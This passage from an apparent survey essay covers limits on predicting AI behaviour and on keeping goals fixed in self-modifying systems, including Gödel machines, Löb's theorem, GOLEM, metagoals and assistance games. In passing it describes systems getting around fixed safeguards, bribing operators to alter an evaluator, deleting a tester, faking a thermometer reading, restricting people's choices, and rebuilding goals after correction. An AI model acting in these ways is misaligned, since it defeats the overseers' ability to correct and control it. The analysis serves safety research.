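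But a checker that can read the system's code can look up θ, and one without the code can still tell the two apart by testing the input 0.05. The barrier holds for a tester who sees only outputs and doesn't know which inputs to test. An outsider testing a company's model is roughly in that position.

Completeness, meaning that a checker approves every safe system, is the easiest property for a designer to give up. If a sound, fast checker rejects a safe heating controller, its designer can rewrite the controller until the checker approves it. Someone deciding whether to accept a finished system can't rewrite it, and may have to reject a safe one.

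### The cost of agreeing on a goal

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a limit that doesn't depend on anyone's computing power. Suppose N agents, some human and some artificial, start with different beliefs and have to agree, to within ε, on how well M objectives are being met. In the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange grows at least as fast as

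M × N² × log(1/ε)

With 100 agents, 50 objectives and ε at 0.01, this comes to about 3.3 million bits, ignoring a constant factor. That is less data than a typical photograph, so the lower limit alone doesn't make the task impractical. The general method that Nayebi proves will work requires far more communication. If the agents accept a 5% chance of failure, its formula gives about 5 × 10^25 messages, again ignoring a constant factor. The amount of communication actually needed could be anywhere between these limits.

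The limit rises in proportion to the number of objectives, so Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of values instead of trying to encode all of them. A designer can do that, but people will still have to discuss which values to include, however good the programming is.

### Small errors that grow

The remaining limits come from the world in which a system acts. In a chaotic process, tiny differences at the start grow until they dominate the result. If a forecaster's error doubles each day, an initial error e becomes e × 2^t after t days. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest one we can tolerate, E, which happens after

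t = log₂(E / e) days

Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every day, our thermometer is accurate to 0.1 degrees, and we can tolerate an error of 3.2 degrees. The forecast is then useful for 5 days. A thermometer twice as accurate gives us only one more day. For a 15-day forecast, we would need to know today's temperature to about a ten-thousandth of a degree.

An even simpler chaotic process starts with a number between 0 and 1, and each day doubles it and drops any whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, the sequence is 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8. Starting from 0.301, it is 0.301, 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264, 0.528, 0.056. The two sequences start 0.001 apart, and after eight days they are 0.744 apart.

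Yet we can predict a lot about them. Both numbers will always stay between 0 and 1, and both sequences have a long-run average of exactly 0.5. Some starting numbers give a different average, such as 0, which stays at 0, but a number picked at random has no real chance of being one of them. Yampolskiy quotes research by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of some more complicated processes was predictable even though the details weren't.

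Averages are less useful when a single bad day can cause disaster. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 is drawn uniformly at random each day, and any number above 0.99 means disaster. On average, 99% of days would be safe, but disaster would usually occur within a few months. The designer of a system whose mistakes are irreversible therefore needs a bound, and may get one from a deliberately cautious model of the world. Averages also stop being useful if the underlying process changes, as a climate can.

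Designers can often prevent errors from growing, too. If two rooms start a degree apart and their radiators switch on and off together, the difference shrinks by a twentieth at every step. A driver also corrects small steering errors before they build up. In *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, Goertzel thought the mathematics of such processes was a particularly appealing tool for predicting whether an AGI would be beneficial. But designers cannot regulate a society the way a thermostat regulates a room, and Goertzel also suspected that chaos might make human minds and societies hard to predict even for a superintelligence.

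### Consequences that never end

Even a bounded system has effects that continue after anyone stops measuring them. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit in what is now southern Germany, around 100 BC, who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Lenman argues that ordinary acts can have consequences on this scale. A slight delay may change which child a couple conceives, and that child's descendants will affect others for as long as there are people, so the effects we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

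Lenman was attacking consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its overall consequences. If he is right, nobody knows whether any human act is beneficial on the whole, so the argument gives no special reason to distrust machines. But it does cast doubt on any prediction that an AGI will be beneficial for all time.

One reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves uses the term "simple cluelessness" for cases where we have no reason to think such effects more likely to follow from one act than from another. If you help someone across the road, the delay might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might walking past. You can therefore ignore both possibilities and act on the benefit you can see. Lenman rejects this because he doubts that ignorance entitles us to treat the possibilities as equally likely.

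Even if Greaves is right about such cases, a designer could recommend switching on a system without being able to say that a good outcome is likely. Suppose a system has a foreseeable benefit of 1 unit, and its unforeseeable effects average zero but typically amount to 1,000 units in either direction. The expected benefit is still 1, but if those effects follow a bell curve, the chance that the system is beneficial overall is only about 50.04%.

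Greaves thinks other cases are harder. A charity that hands out mosquito nets saves children's lives, and this may affect the size of later populations in ways that could be good or bad. We have specific reasons on each side and no obvious way to weigh them. She calls this complex cluelessness, and the decision to build an AGI is surely an example. One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. This represents our uncertainty more honestly, but if the expected outcome is good under some of those probabilities and bad under others, we still don't know what to do.

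The most practical reply is to set a time limit. Goertzel's G covers only s steps, which makes predictions about it testable. To illustrate judging without a time limit, Großmann imagines an AI system that invents the transformer in 2000. If transformers later caused severe harm, judging the invention by its eventual consequences would mean reclassifying it as misaligned, however reasonable it had seemed. Großmann prefers the approach of negligence law, where judgement depends on what people could have known at the time.

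A time limit does not justify ignoring permanent effects. Some of these are much easier to predict than the example of Lenman's bandit might suggest. If humanity dies out this century, a designer can predict that it will still be extinct in the next without tracing anyone's descendants.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, but a forecast about an AI system can affect what people do with it. Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability p that a new model will cause a serious accident. The higher the figure, the more care people take, so that the true probability becomes

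0.3 − 0.5 × p

If the forecaster publishes 30%, the true figure drops to 15% and the forecast is wrong, but if the forecaster publishes 20%, the true figure is 20%. As long as people's responses have no sudden jumps, at least one forecast remains correct after everyone has heard it.

Sudden responses to a forecast can make it impossible to publish an accurate one. Imagine that a regulator blocks any model with a published risk above 10%, and that a model has a 20% chance of causing an accident if the company releases it. If the forecast is above 10%, the regulator blocks the model and the risk falls to zero, but if the forecast is 10% or lower, the release goes ahead and the risk is 20%, so no published figure can be right. The forecaster can avoid the problem by stating a condition, such as "20% if the company releases this model". That forecast remains correct after a ban, though nobody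 can then test it.

A system can also react to a prediction about itself. If a program reads a forecast of its next action and then does the opposite, any forecast it reads will be wrong. Turing's proof uses the same trick. A designer can prevent this by leaving out the reaction or keeping the forecast secret, but someone who knows nothing about the program can't assume that it won't react this way.

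Predictions can also appear to confirm themselves. Großmann describes a study by Ensign and colleagues of how this happens in predictive policing. When a system sends more police to an area, they record more crime there, and the system then sends even more police. If two districts have equal crime and share one patrol that always goes to the district with more recorded crime, the first recorded crime decides where it goes. If that crime is in the northern district, the patrol goes there every day, and after a year all the records are from the north. Each record is accurate, but together they don't show which district has more crime. Sending the patrol to a random district on some days would reveal the mistake.

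Prediction is hardest when a system changes the values that people use to judge it, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may become more willing to let them make decisions. Goertzel similarly expected that if an AGI took its goals from the changing wishes of a population, talking to the AGI would change those wishes, and the goals would drift in directions that nobody had predicted.

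A forecast that people will approve of a system's effects could come true because the system changed their values. The designer could instead measure the effects against the values people held at the start. This would give the prediction a fixed target but also preserve mistakes in those values. Someone who did this 200 years ago might have built a system that treated slavery as acceptable.

### Designers and inspectors

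An inspector who must decide whether a program from an unknown source is safe has no method that will always give a correct answer. The program could be anything, so the halting problem, Rice's theorem and the worst-case complexity of verification all apply. The inspector can still refuse to approve programs that are too hard to check.

A designer starting from scratch can avoid most of these limits by writing only programs that are easy to check. This doesn't work for chaos or the unknowable distant future, because those limits depend on the world and on how far ahead the designer wants to predict. Good design can keep some errors from growing and limit what a system can affect, but it can't make society predictable.

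The developers of today's models are between the two. They chose the training data and the rewards, but nobody wrote the resulting policy or selected it because it was easy to verify. When predicting what the finished model will do, they are much closer to the inspector, although they can look inside the model and train it again. They do write the software around the model, such as the code that limits its spending or requires a person's approval before it deletes anything, and they can make that software simple enough to prove correct.

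## Keeping goals fixed while a system rewrites itself

A proof about a program holds only until the program changes. A system that rewrites itself might change the code that determines its goals.

Many forecasts about a general system start from its goals, like Yudkowsky's forecast that his friend would get him to the airport. If the friend changes his mind halfway, he will use his skill and knowledge to take them somewhere else, and the forecast will be useless rather than slightly wrong.

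Goertzel (2008), in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, called this problem "goal drift". An AGI starts with one top-level goal, revises its code many times, and ends up with a different goal because of unintended side effects. Suppose each revision of the heating controller shifts its target temperature by a hundredth of a degree, too little to worry anyone. After 10,000 revisions, the target will typically be about 1 degree off if the shifts go up and down at random, but 100 degrees off if they all go the same way.

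A system that judges revisions by its present goal has some natural protection against changes to that goal. A controller whose goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees can predict that a version with a goal of 10 degrees would make the room cold, so it has a reason to reject that version. But this works only for changes the system makes deliberately and whose effects it predicts correctly.

A reader pointed out an exception under Goertzel's post. Keeping G as a goal is usually the best way to achieve G, but when it isn't, the system seems to have no reason to keep it. For example, a donor might offer a hospital a billion pounds if the AI that runs it stops caring about the hospital. An AI that cares only about the hospital should accept. From its old goal, we can correctly predict that the hospital will get the money, but not what the AI will do next.

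In 2010 Goertzel distinguished choosing good goals from building a system that keeps them, and called a system "steadfast" if it pursues the same goals over a long period. Proposals for steadfast systems differ mainly in what a system must establish before it changes itself, and the most demanding proposal requires a proof.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer that runs two programs side by side. One deals with the outside world and could be an ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs that a change to the machine's own software would be useful. It starts from axioms, which are statements it takes as true, about:

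- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory
- the environment, which may be uncertain
- the machine's initial software, including the proof searcher
- the utility function u, which is usually the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life.

The searcher produces candidate rewrites and tries to prove that they are worth making. The machine runs a rewrite only when it has proved a "target theorem", which has the form

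u(switch to the rewrite now) > u(keep the present software)

Suppose the machine has a million steps left and earns 1 unit of reward every 100 steps, or 10,000 units in all. A rewrite would take 1,000 steps to install and then double the rate, for a total of 19,980 units. To establish the theorem, the machine must also prove that switching now beats waiting, because its present software includes the searcher, which might find something better if it keeps going. Schmidhuber's main theorem is that any rewrite that passes this test is the best choice in that sense, as long as the axioms are consistent.

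The machine doesn't have to calculate either side exactly. For instance, it might easily prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the new version. A rewrite can replace almost any of the software, including the searcher.

The machine has a very strong internal guarantee of goal stability, mainly because it judges every rewrite by its current u. It can adopt a new goal only if doing so serves the old one, as in the hospital case. The need for proof also prevents accidental drift, because a proof that a rewrite is useful must account for any harmful side effect that the machine's axioms describe.

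Whether a proof justifies a rewrite depends on the axioms, however. A machine with inconsistent axioms can prove anything, including that it should erase its own memory. Consistent axioms can still be false. If one of them rules out frost, a machine controlling a heating system might prove that it should delete the frost protection. The utility function can also measure the wrong thing, such as the thermometer's reading instead of the room's warmth.

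The machine also has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful. People often adopt useful changes without a proof, after trying them out, which counts against Schmidhuber's reassurance that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. A Gödel machine could learn from trials too, but only if somebody gave it axioms about how trial results relate to later performance. Writing such axioms may be feasible for a single computer program, but nobody knows how to write them for a society. Goertzel thought the whole design was unlikely ever to be practical.

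### Why a system can't simply trust its own proofs

A rewrite may include a new proof searcher, which will then approve further rewrites. The machine needs a reason to trust those later decisions before it installs the new searcher. Researchers call this the tiling problem. In LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, an agent "tiles" itself when it creates successors with similar goals, which create further successors, and so on. Abram Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* treats the problem as part of a broader question about when one intelligence can trust another. He thinks self-trust is the bottleneck in avoiding harmful self-modification.

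Take an agent, the parent, that acts only when it can prove in a system of logic, T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a child that will follow the same rule with the same T, but will find proofs much faster. The parent first has to prove that everything the child does will be safe. It might reason like this:

1. The child does something, b, only if it has found a proof in T that b is safe.
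2. So if the child does b, then T proves that b is safe.
3. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
4. So if the child does b, then b is safe.

The parent has to prove line 3 in T, which is almost never possible, even though the line seems obvious to anyone who trusts T. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955: if T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T also proves P. The parent can therefore prove line 3 only for actions that T already proves safe. It would have to prove the child's actions safe one at a time instead of relying on the child's judgement, which defeats the purpose of building a faster child.

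The proof of the theorem uses a strange sentence. For any statement P, one can construct a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P". Now assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Reasoning in T, we can argue:

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so T also proves that it proves L.
2. L states that if T proves L, then P. Putting these together, T proves P.
3. By our assumption, P is then true.
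4. We have shown that if T proves L, then P. But that is just what L states, so we have proved L.
5. Since T proves L, it follows that P.

If a formal theory T could prove, for every statement P, that P is true whenever T proves it, then T would prove every statement, including that 0 equals 1.

Schmidhuber points out that a proof of a target theorem automatically covers all the later rewrites that the first rewrite affects. This holds when the machine finds such a proof, but Löb's theorem suggests that it will often fail to find one if the new software will rely on proofs of its own. Changes that don't affect later reasoning are easier to justify. If a rewrite only speeds up the routine that switches a radiator on, the later rewrites may be the same whether or not the machine makes the change, so they cancel out of the comparison.

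A reply in *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* explains that MIRI's work on the subject began with the obvious solution, which is to require a safety proof for every change. This works as long as the parent system checks each change itself, but breaks down when the parent has to approve, in advance, a child that will do the checking from then on. The rule also blocks safe changes that have no proof.

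### Partial remedies

One remedy is to give each child a slightly weaker logic than its parent's. Let T₁ be T with an extra axiom that everything T proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁₀ can trust a child that uses T₉, because T₁₀ includes the axiom that everything T₉ proves is true. But the tenth descendant uses T itself, and the method can't continue. The designer could start from a much higher number, but any number chosen in advance limits how many generations there can be.

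Another approach is never to replace the checker. A reader commenting on *Seeking Collaborators* preferred research that assumes a "fixed meta level", meaning a part of the learning algorithm that stays the same while the rest becomes very powerful. This removes the need to trust a new checker, but makes everything depend on the original.

A third remedy is to give up certainty. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The probabilities work like prices in a market. A share in "the billionth digit of pi is 7" pays £1 if the statement is true, and sells for about 10p until somebody works out the digit. The prices must be such that no trader using a reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

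A reasoner of this kind eventually comes to trust its later self. From then on, if it learns that its better-informed future self will give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement about 90% or more now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the reasoner never has to prove that all its proofs are correct. But there is no useful limit on how long this trust takes to develop, so a system could make an irreversible mistake long before it had learned how far to trust itself. The known algorithm is also far too slow to run on anything but tiny problems.

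Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have proved a more direct result about tiling. If an agent's beliefs are coherent and it knows all their logical consequences, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. No real agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs, so *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* considers an agent that makes mistakes in predicting its own best future choice. If those mistakes are never bigger than ε, no self-modification will look better to the agent by more than ε. This is encouraging because it means small errors don't build up into large ones. But the limit has to hold for every modification the agent might consider, including ones that change what it will observe later, and the errors have to shrink towards zero as it learns. The result doesn't show that a real agent would meet either condition.

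### SOMA

Goertzel's post of 14 March 2010 proposed a less demanding relative of the Gödel machine, which he called the Simple Optimization Machine, or SOMA. It doesn't need a proof before each step. Instead, it has two objectives:

- to achieve G as well as possible while obeying the constraints C
- to make it as simple as possible to estimate, from the available data, how well it will do that.

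The second objective gives the system a reason to reject any rewrite that would make the system harder to predict. Goertzel asked which systems have effects that people can feasibly estimate, and SOMA leaves the system to work this out as it learns.

He left open how to measure simplicity. One could count the simulations it takes to estimate a system's chance of success, p, to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The number is about

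3.84 × p × (1 − p) / 0.01²

That is 9,600 simulations if p is 0.5, but only 380 if p is 0.99 or 0.01. Unfortunately, the measure favours systems that nearly always fail as much as reliable ones, because both are easy to predict.

Another possible measure is the time an expert needs to check an argument that the system will succeed. This is closer to what people want, but a system that tried to reduce that time might learn which arguments convince experts, whether or not those arguments are correct.

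The weight given to the second objective matters as much as how it is measured. Suppose a clever heating controller scores 10 for comfort but only 2 for simplicity, a basic thermostat scores 6 and 8, and a controller that never switches anything on scores 0 and 10. If a point of simplicity is worth λ points of comfort, the clever controller wins when λ is below two thirds, the thermostat wins when λ is between two thirds and 3, and the controller that never switches anything on wins when λ is above 3.

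Goertzel also suggested a fixed minimum for simplicity, such as what well-educated people without artificial enhancement could understand. This would stop the system from giving up too much simplicity for a better score on G. The system would lose some capability, but perhaps less than one might expect, because people can estimate a system's results without following its reasoning. If an AI designs a drug in a way that nobody understands, a clinical trial can still show how well the drug works. An equally obscure plan for reforming a country's economy couldn't be tested in a trial, so the AI might have to settle for a worse plan that economists understood.

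The biggest danger is that SOMA could make prediction easier by simplifying the world instead of itself. Goertzel expected it to keep modifying both to serve its objectives. A heating controller, for example, could improve its forecasts by locking the windows, because the person who opens them is the hardest thing to predict about the room. On a larger scale, a society in which people have few choices is easier to predict than a free one. The constraints would have to prevent the system from limiting people's choices in this way, which requires someone to specify which freedoms matter.

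SOMA is an idea about what a system's goals should be, and Goertzel said it wasn't a design for an AGI. Nothing in its two objectives keeps them fixed, so a rewrite with an unnoticed side effect could alter either of them, or the way the system measures simplicity.

### GOLEM

Three days later, Goertzel described a structure for protecting a goal of any kind. A Chinese friend had joked that a self-modifying AI needed a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and keep nagging it about its original goals, and he realised that his design contained one. He soon renamed it GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-architecture. Any AGI software can go inside it. The main parts are:

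- the operating program, which controls what the system does at the moment
- the goal evaluator, which gives a score to any possible future
- the history store, which records what the system has done and observed
- the predictor, which estimates how likely a given operating program is to lead to a given future
- the searcher, which looks for better programs
- the tester, which checks how well a predictor would have done on past data
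- the metaprogram, which runs the whole process and divides computing time among its parts.

The system can replace its operating program, predictor and searcher. The tester, the metaprogram and the goal evaluator stay fixed.

Suppose GOLEM runs the heating controller. The metaprogram first uses the searcher to find a candidate for a better predictor. The tester then runs the old and new predictors on three months of stored readings, checking how well each forecasts later readings from earlier ones. The old predictor is wrong by 0.8 degrees on average and the new one by 0.5, so the metaprogram installs the new one. Next, it uses the searcher to find three candidates for a better operating program. The predictor forecasts what each would lead to, and the goal evaluator scores the results.

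| Operating program | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Present thresholds, 19 and 21 | Room comfortable 75% of the time | 0.75 |
| Both thresholds at 20 | Room comfortable 98% of the time | 0.98 |
| Thermometer always reports 20 | Room comfortable 10% of the time | 0.10 |
| Clever new program that deletes the tester | Room comfortable 99% of the time | 0 |

The program with the fake thermometer scores poorly because the evaluator scores the predicted state of the room, not the thermometer reading. The last program scores zero because Goertzel made preserving the structure part of the goal. The metaprogram installs the program with both thresholds set to 20. It may also replace the searcher if another one would find better programs. The cycle then repeats.

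Goertzel thought one could very likely prove that a system like this would keep its structure while trying to maximise its goal, assuming that the goal evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. But he only conjectured this theorem, and put a proof aside partway through. Nine days later, in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent*, he reported having some handwritten proofs but called the theorems "pretty weak". In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he still described only a sketch of a formal argument that GOLEM may be steadfast.

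Even a complete proof would be only an internal guarantee and wouldn't show that the system's predictions are right. The tester can compare predictions only with past events, so a good record is weak evidence that predictions will be accurate for an operating program unlike any the system has run.

### Can the evaluator do its job?

The argument depends mostly on its assumption about the evaluator, as Goertzel acknowledged. He thought that once the structure was in place, making an AGI predictably beneficial would mostly require building a good evaluator. The evaluator has to judge possible futures in which a superhuman system has acted on the world. Demski asked him whether a narrow AI could do that.

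Goertzel replied that the evaluator would have to be a giant simulation engine but wouldn't need any goals. If a second AGI had to improve the evaluator, that AGI would need an evaluator too, and so on until one evaluator was simple enough not to need improving by an AGI. After more discussion, he adopted a version of Demski's suggestion, in which the system keeps a slow, fixed evaluator and uses the searcher to learn faster programs that imitate it.

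This saves time, but the imitations will contain errors, and a search for high scores tends to select programs that those errors overrate. Suppose a fast evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the searcher tries 10,000 operating programs that are all equally good. The winner will appear to be about 0.19 better than it is, because it is the program with the largest error in its favor. GOLEM could reduce the problem by running the slow evaluator on the finalists, but any mistakes in the slow evaluator would remain.

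The evaluator must also keep working as the world changes. Goertzel thought the really hard problem was updating the details of a goal while preserving its spirit, which he called very subjective. He suggested using coherent aggregated volition as the evaluator, which would leave the updating to people.

Mike Tintner, a member of the mailing list where Goertzel discussed the design, objected that a steadfast AGI is a contradiction. He argued that people convert to new religions, change their politics and turn from greed to altruism, and that a system that couldn't do anything similar would be narrow AI. Goertzel asked him to imagine a man whose only aim is to please an alien god on a mountain. If the god tells him to do new science, make art and help cure suffering, he can be very creative without ever changing that aim. This is a good answer to the claim that fixed goals prevent intelligence,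 but it doesn't show that a fixed goal is a good idea, since the man would be just as creative serving a cruel god.

By 2021, Goertzel distinguished a fixed GOLEM from an adaptive one, in which experience can change every part. He thought the fixed version was better suited to rigorous safety proofs, but the adaptive version would learn better. He also found it peculiar to permanently constrain an advanced mind with requirements from a far less advanced one.

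### The case against unchangeable parts

Goertzel went further three years later in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), where he strongly doubts that unchangeable parts will work for AGI at or above the human level. He also rejects guardrails in the motivational system and the use of other AIs as guardians. A system with some fixed parts and some highly adaptable ones will often find ways around the fixed parts. It could also ask people to change what it can't change itself, or bribe or bargain with them to do so. Guardians don't solve the problem, because they need suitable motives of their own.

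This is a problem for GOLEM, which relies on fixed parts and assumes that nobody will tamper with the hardware. If an operator accepted a bribe to replace the evaluator, that assumption would fail and the theorem would no longer apply. GOLEM has a partial defence because its goal includes preserving its own structure, so a program that planned to bribe the operator should score zero. But the evaluator can only penalise a plan that the predictor has foreseen. The metaprogram chooses the operating program for its expected behaviour, and if that program is itself a general intelligence, its actual behaviour could be different.

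Goertzel gives reasons for his criticism but doesn't prove it, and it applies to some fixed parts more than others. For example, a spending limit that a bank enforces is much harder to get around than a sentence in a program's instructions. His argument gets stronger as a system becomes able to do more and deals with more people.

### Metagoals

His alternative is to make the system want to manage its goals sensibly. A metagoal is a goal about goals. Let G(t) now be the system's own goals at time t, let N be a fixed interval, and let d measure how different two sets of goals are. The simplest metagoal is to ensure that

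d(G(t+N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t−N))

for some number c below 1. Each change in the system's goals has to be smaller than the previous one by at least that factor.

The idea comes from the contraction mapping theorem. Let F be a rule that turns any point into another point, and suppose it always brings points closer together, so that for any x and y

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

where c is again below 1. Then, as long as the space has no gaps, there is exactly one fixed point, which F leaves where it is. Repeating the rule from any starting point leads towards it, and after n steps the distance is at most cⁿ times what it was at the start.

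Suppose a controller revises its target temperature by the rule F(x) = 0.8x + 4. The fixed point is 20, because 0.8 × 20 + 4 = 20. If the target starts at 30, its distance from the fixed point falls like this:

10, 8, 6.4, 5.12, 4.10, 3.28, 2.62, 2.10, 1.68, 1.34, 1.07

After ten steps, the distance is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, of what it was.

If we change the 4 to a 1, the factor is still 0.8 and the theorem still applies, but the fixed point is 5. A controller that starts with a sensible target of 20 will have a target of 6.6 after ten revisions, and will eventually keep the room at 5 degrees. The theorem guarantees that the system will converge to the fixed point, but not that the fixed point is good.

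The metagoal limits each change to at most c times the size of the last one, and it doesn't refer to the original goals either. If c is 0.8 and the first change has a size of 1, all the changes together come to at most 1 / (1 − 0.8), or 5. A designer who can keep the first change small can therefore keep the total small too. The constant factor is essential, because changes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also keep shrinking, but their total grows without limit.

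The metagoal alone also doesn't guarantee that a system meets the theorem's condition. For example, one controller starts with a target of 20 degrees and raises it by 1.5 degrees, then 1.05, with each change 70% as large as the last, and ends up at 25. Another starts at 10, lowers its target by the same amounts and ends up at 5. Both satisfy the metagoal with c at 0.8, but their targets start 10 degrees apart and finish 20 apart, while the theorem requires them to get closer. Goertzel argues informally that a system with the metagoal would behave like a contraction on average, but says he has only roughly sketched the proofs.

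### What could go wrong with a metagoal

Goertzel lists seven ways his argument might fail. For example, the system might devote too little effort to the metagoal, or events might disturb its goals faster than the metagoal can settle them. Rare but extreme events could outweigh a good average. The system might have several stable states and jump between them, or its later self-modifications might slowly weaken the metagoal.

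The choice of d, the measure of how much a goal has changed, is an especially serious problem. "Never harm a patient" and "Ever harm a patient" differ by one letter, so if d measured differences in wording, it would be tiny for a disastrous change. It would be better to compare what the system would do under each goal, but that would require predicting the system's behavior, which stable goals were supposed to make possible.

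In more flexible versions, the metagoal and even the measure d can change, as long as their changes also get smaller over time. Goertzel describes "moderated goal evolution" as well, which lets goals keep changing at a limited pace. If a system may move its goals by up to 1 unit a year, its goals next year will be close to today's, but after a century they could be 100 units away. Such a limit is useful only for short-term predictions, unless the changes tend to cancel out.

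Goertzel turns to Schauder's theorem for that purpose. The theorem requires small changes in a system to have small effects and its possible states to stay within a suitably limited space. Under those conditions a fixed point exists, but there could be many, and the theorem gives no method for finding one. The system would have to search for an approximate one, perhaps by simulating many altered versions of itself. Goertzel argues that such a system would have to remain simple enough to understand itself. This requirement resembles SOMA's second objective, except that a superhuman system could understand itself without anyone else being able to understand it.

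He expects real systems to combine several metagoals. One of his examples keeps goals stable or slow to change in normal conditions, relaxes these limits on change if the system has been failing to achieve its goals for a long time, and may drop them if its survival or growth seems impossible otherwise. Living creatures may well work like this. This arrangement is poor for prediction because the goals would be least reliable in an emergency, when people would most need to know what the system would do.

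Goertzel accepts that none of this guarantees anything, and calls it foolish to think we could strongly constrain advanced self-modifying systems. He has hoped they would tend towards good values anyway. Goertzel and colleagues quote his intuition that if a system like GOLEM converges on anything, it will more likely be something compassionate. But in a 2026 debate that Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Goertzel said he had not quite managed to convince himself that a superintelligence would probably converge on compassionate values.

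### Goals that grow back

Goertzel revised the theory again in 2026, in *Goals That Grow Back*. He now asks what would happen if somebody deleted the sentence that states a system's goal. He thinks most present-day AI systems would lose the goal. If a person who values honesty somehow lost that value, it would probably grow back, because it also exists in the person's habits, memories and relationships.

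He distinguishes three degrees to which a system can have a goal. A goal is "stored" if a statement of it exists somewhere in the system, "stable" if the system's deliberate changes don't lead away from it, and "possessed" if the system's ordinary thinking would restore it after damage. The 2024 metagoals dealt with changes that a system chooses, whereas this version also covers forgetting, corrupted data and tampering.

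Goertzel describes a measure of how far a system is from holding a goal securely, with 0 as the best value. Damage and deliberate changes raise it, and repair lowers it. Suppose each round of changes and damage adds 1, and repair halves the total before the next round. The peaks will be 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, never reaching 2. But if repair subtracts only 0.9 each time, the total rises by 0.1 per round and reaches 100 after 1,000 rounds, even though each round looks harmless by itself.

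A system could therefore make bigger changes if it allowed more time for repair between them. It would also need to protect the repair process, because an attacker could gradually erase the goal without altering it directly, by depriving that process of computing time.

This version has the advantage of being testable. Researchers could copy a system, delete the statement of a goal along with some of the memories that support it, and measure how long the goal takes to return. They could then predict how it would recover from kinds of damage they hadn't tried. Goertzel wants to do this with OmegaClaw agents. His *Seeding RSI Toward ASI* describes them as language models in a loop with a store of structured knowledge and a reasoning system. When he wrote *Goals That Grow Back*, the mathematics was finished but he had not yet run the experiments.

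The evidence so far is anecdotal. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel describes an agent called Max that read a mathematical paper about honesty, compared it with its own past behaviour and modified itself accordingly. The story doesn't establish that Max became more honest, or that any improvement would survive further changes. A deletion test could help to show whether it would.

Goertzel asks whether persistence is the same as goodness or just stubbornness. A system that restores a goal after damage will also restore it after a correction. If the developers of a care-home system discovered that they had taught it to value quiet residents over healthy ones, deleting that goal wouldn't be enough, because the system could rebuild it from thousands of memories of quiet residents. The designer has to be fairly sure that a goal is right before making it so hard to remove. Until then, a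 goal that people can delete is safer.

### Choosing successors by their test scores

The self-modifying systems built so far require much less than any of these designs. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cites two coding agents, SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine, that rewrite their own source code. The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after Schmidhuber's design but has no proof searcher. It makes altered copies of itself and selects among them by their scores on a set of programming tasks.

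Judging self-improving agents by test scores is practical because nobody has to write axioms about the world. But in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that a high score isn't a reliable sign that an agent will be good at improving itself further. They proposed judging an agent by how well its descendants do.

Programming scores are also very weak evidence about an agent's goals. Two agents could write equally good code even if one of them no longer cared whether it had permission to run that code. Developers could add a test for this, but the more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is that a faulty one will pass. If a test catches 99% of the agents whose goals have changed for the worse, and the search produces 100 such agents, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass.

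## Systems that act on their own uncertainty

A system that protects its goal against every change also protects any mistake in that goal, so some designers prefer a system that isn't sure it is right. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, starts from uncertainty about what people want, which gives a system a reason to let them correct it. His approach leads to theorems about expected benefit. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, derives theorems about limits on harm from a system's uncertainty about how the world works, which gives it a reason to hold back when it might do harm.

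### Three principles and a game

Russell calls his aim "provably beneficial" AI. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he bases it on three principles:

- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as well as possible.
- The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
- Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The heating controller's designer chose a range of 18 to 22 degrees, and nothing the occupant does can change it. Under Russell's principles, a controller would instead treat each turn of a dial as evidence about the temperature the occupant likes.

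The mathematical version of this idea is the assistance game. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a human, H, and a robot, R, always receive the same payoff. The game consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability that the world moves from one state to another, given what both players do
- a number or list of numbers, θ, that describes the human's preferences and that only H can see
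- a reward for each step, which depends on the state, both actions and θ
- starting probabilities for the state and for θ
- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

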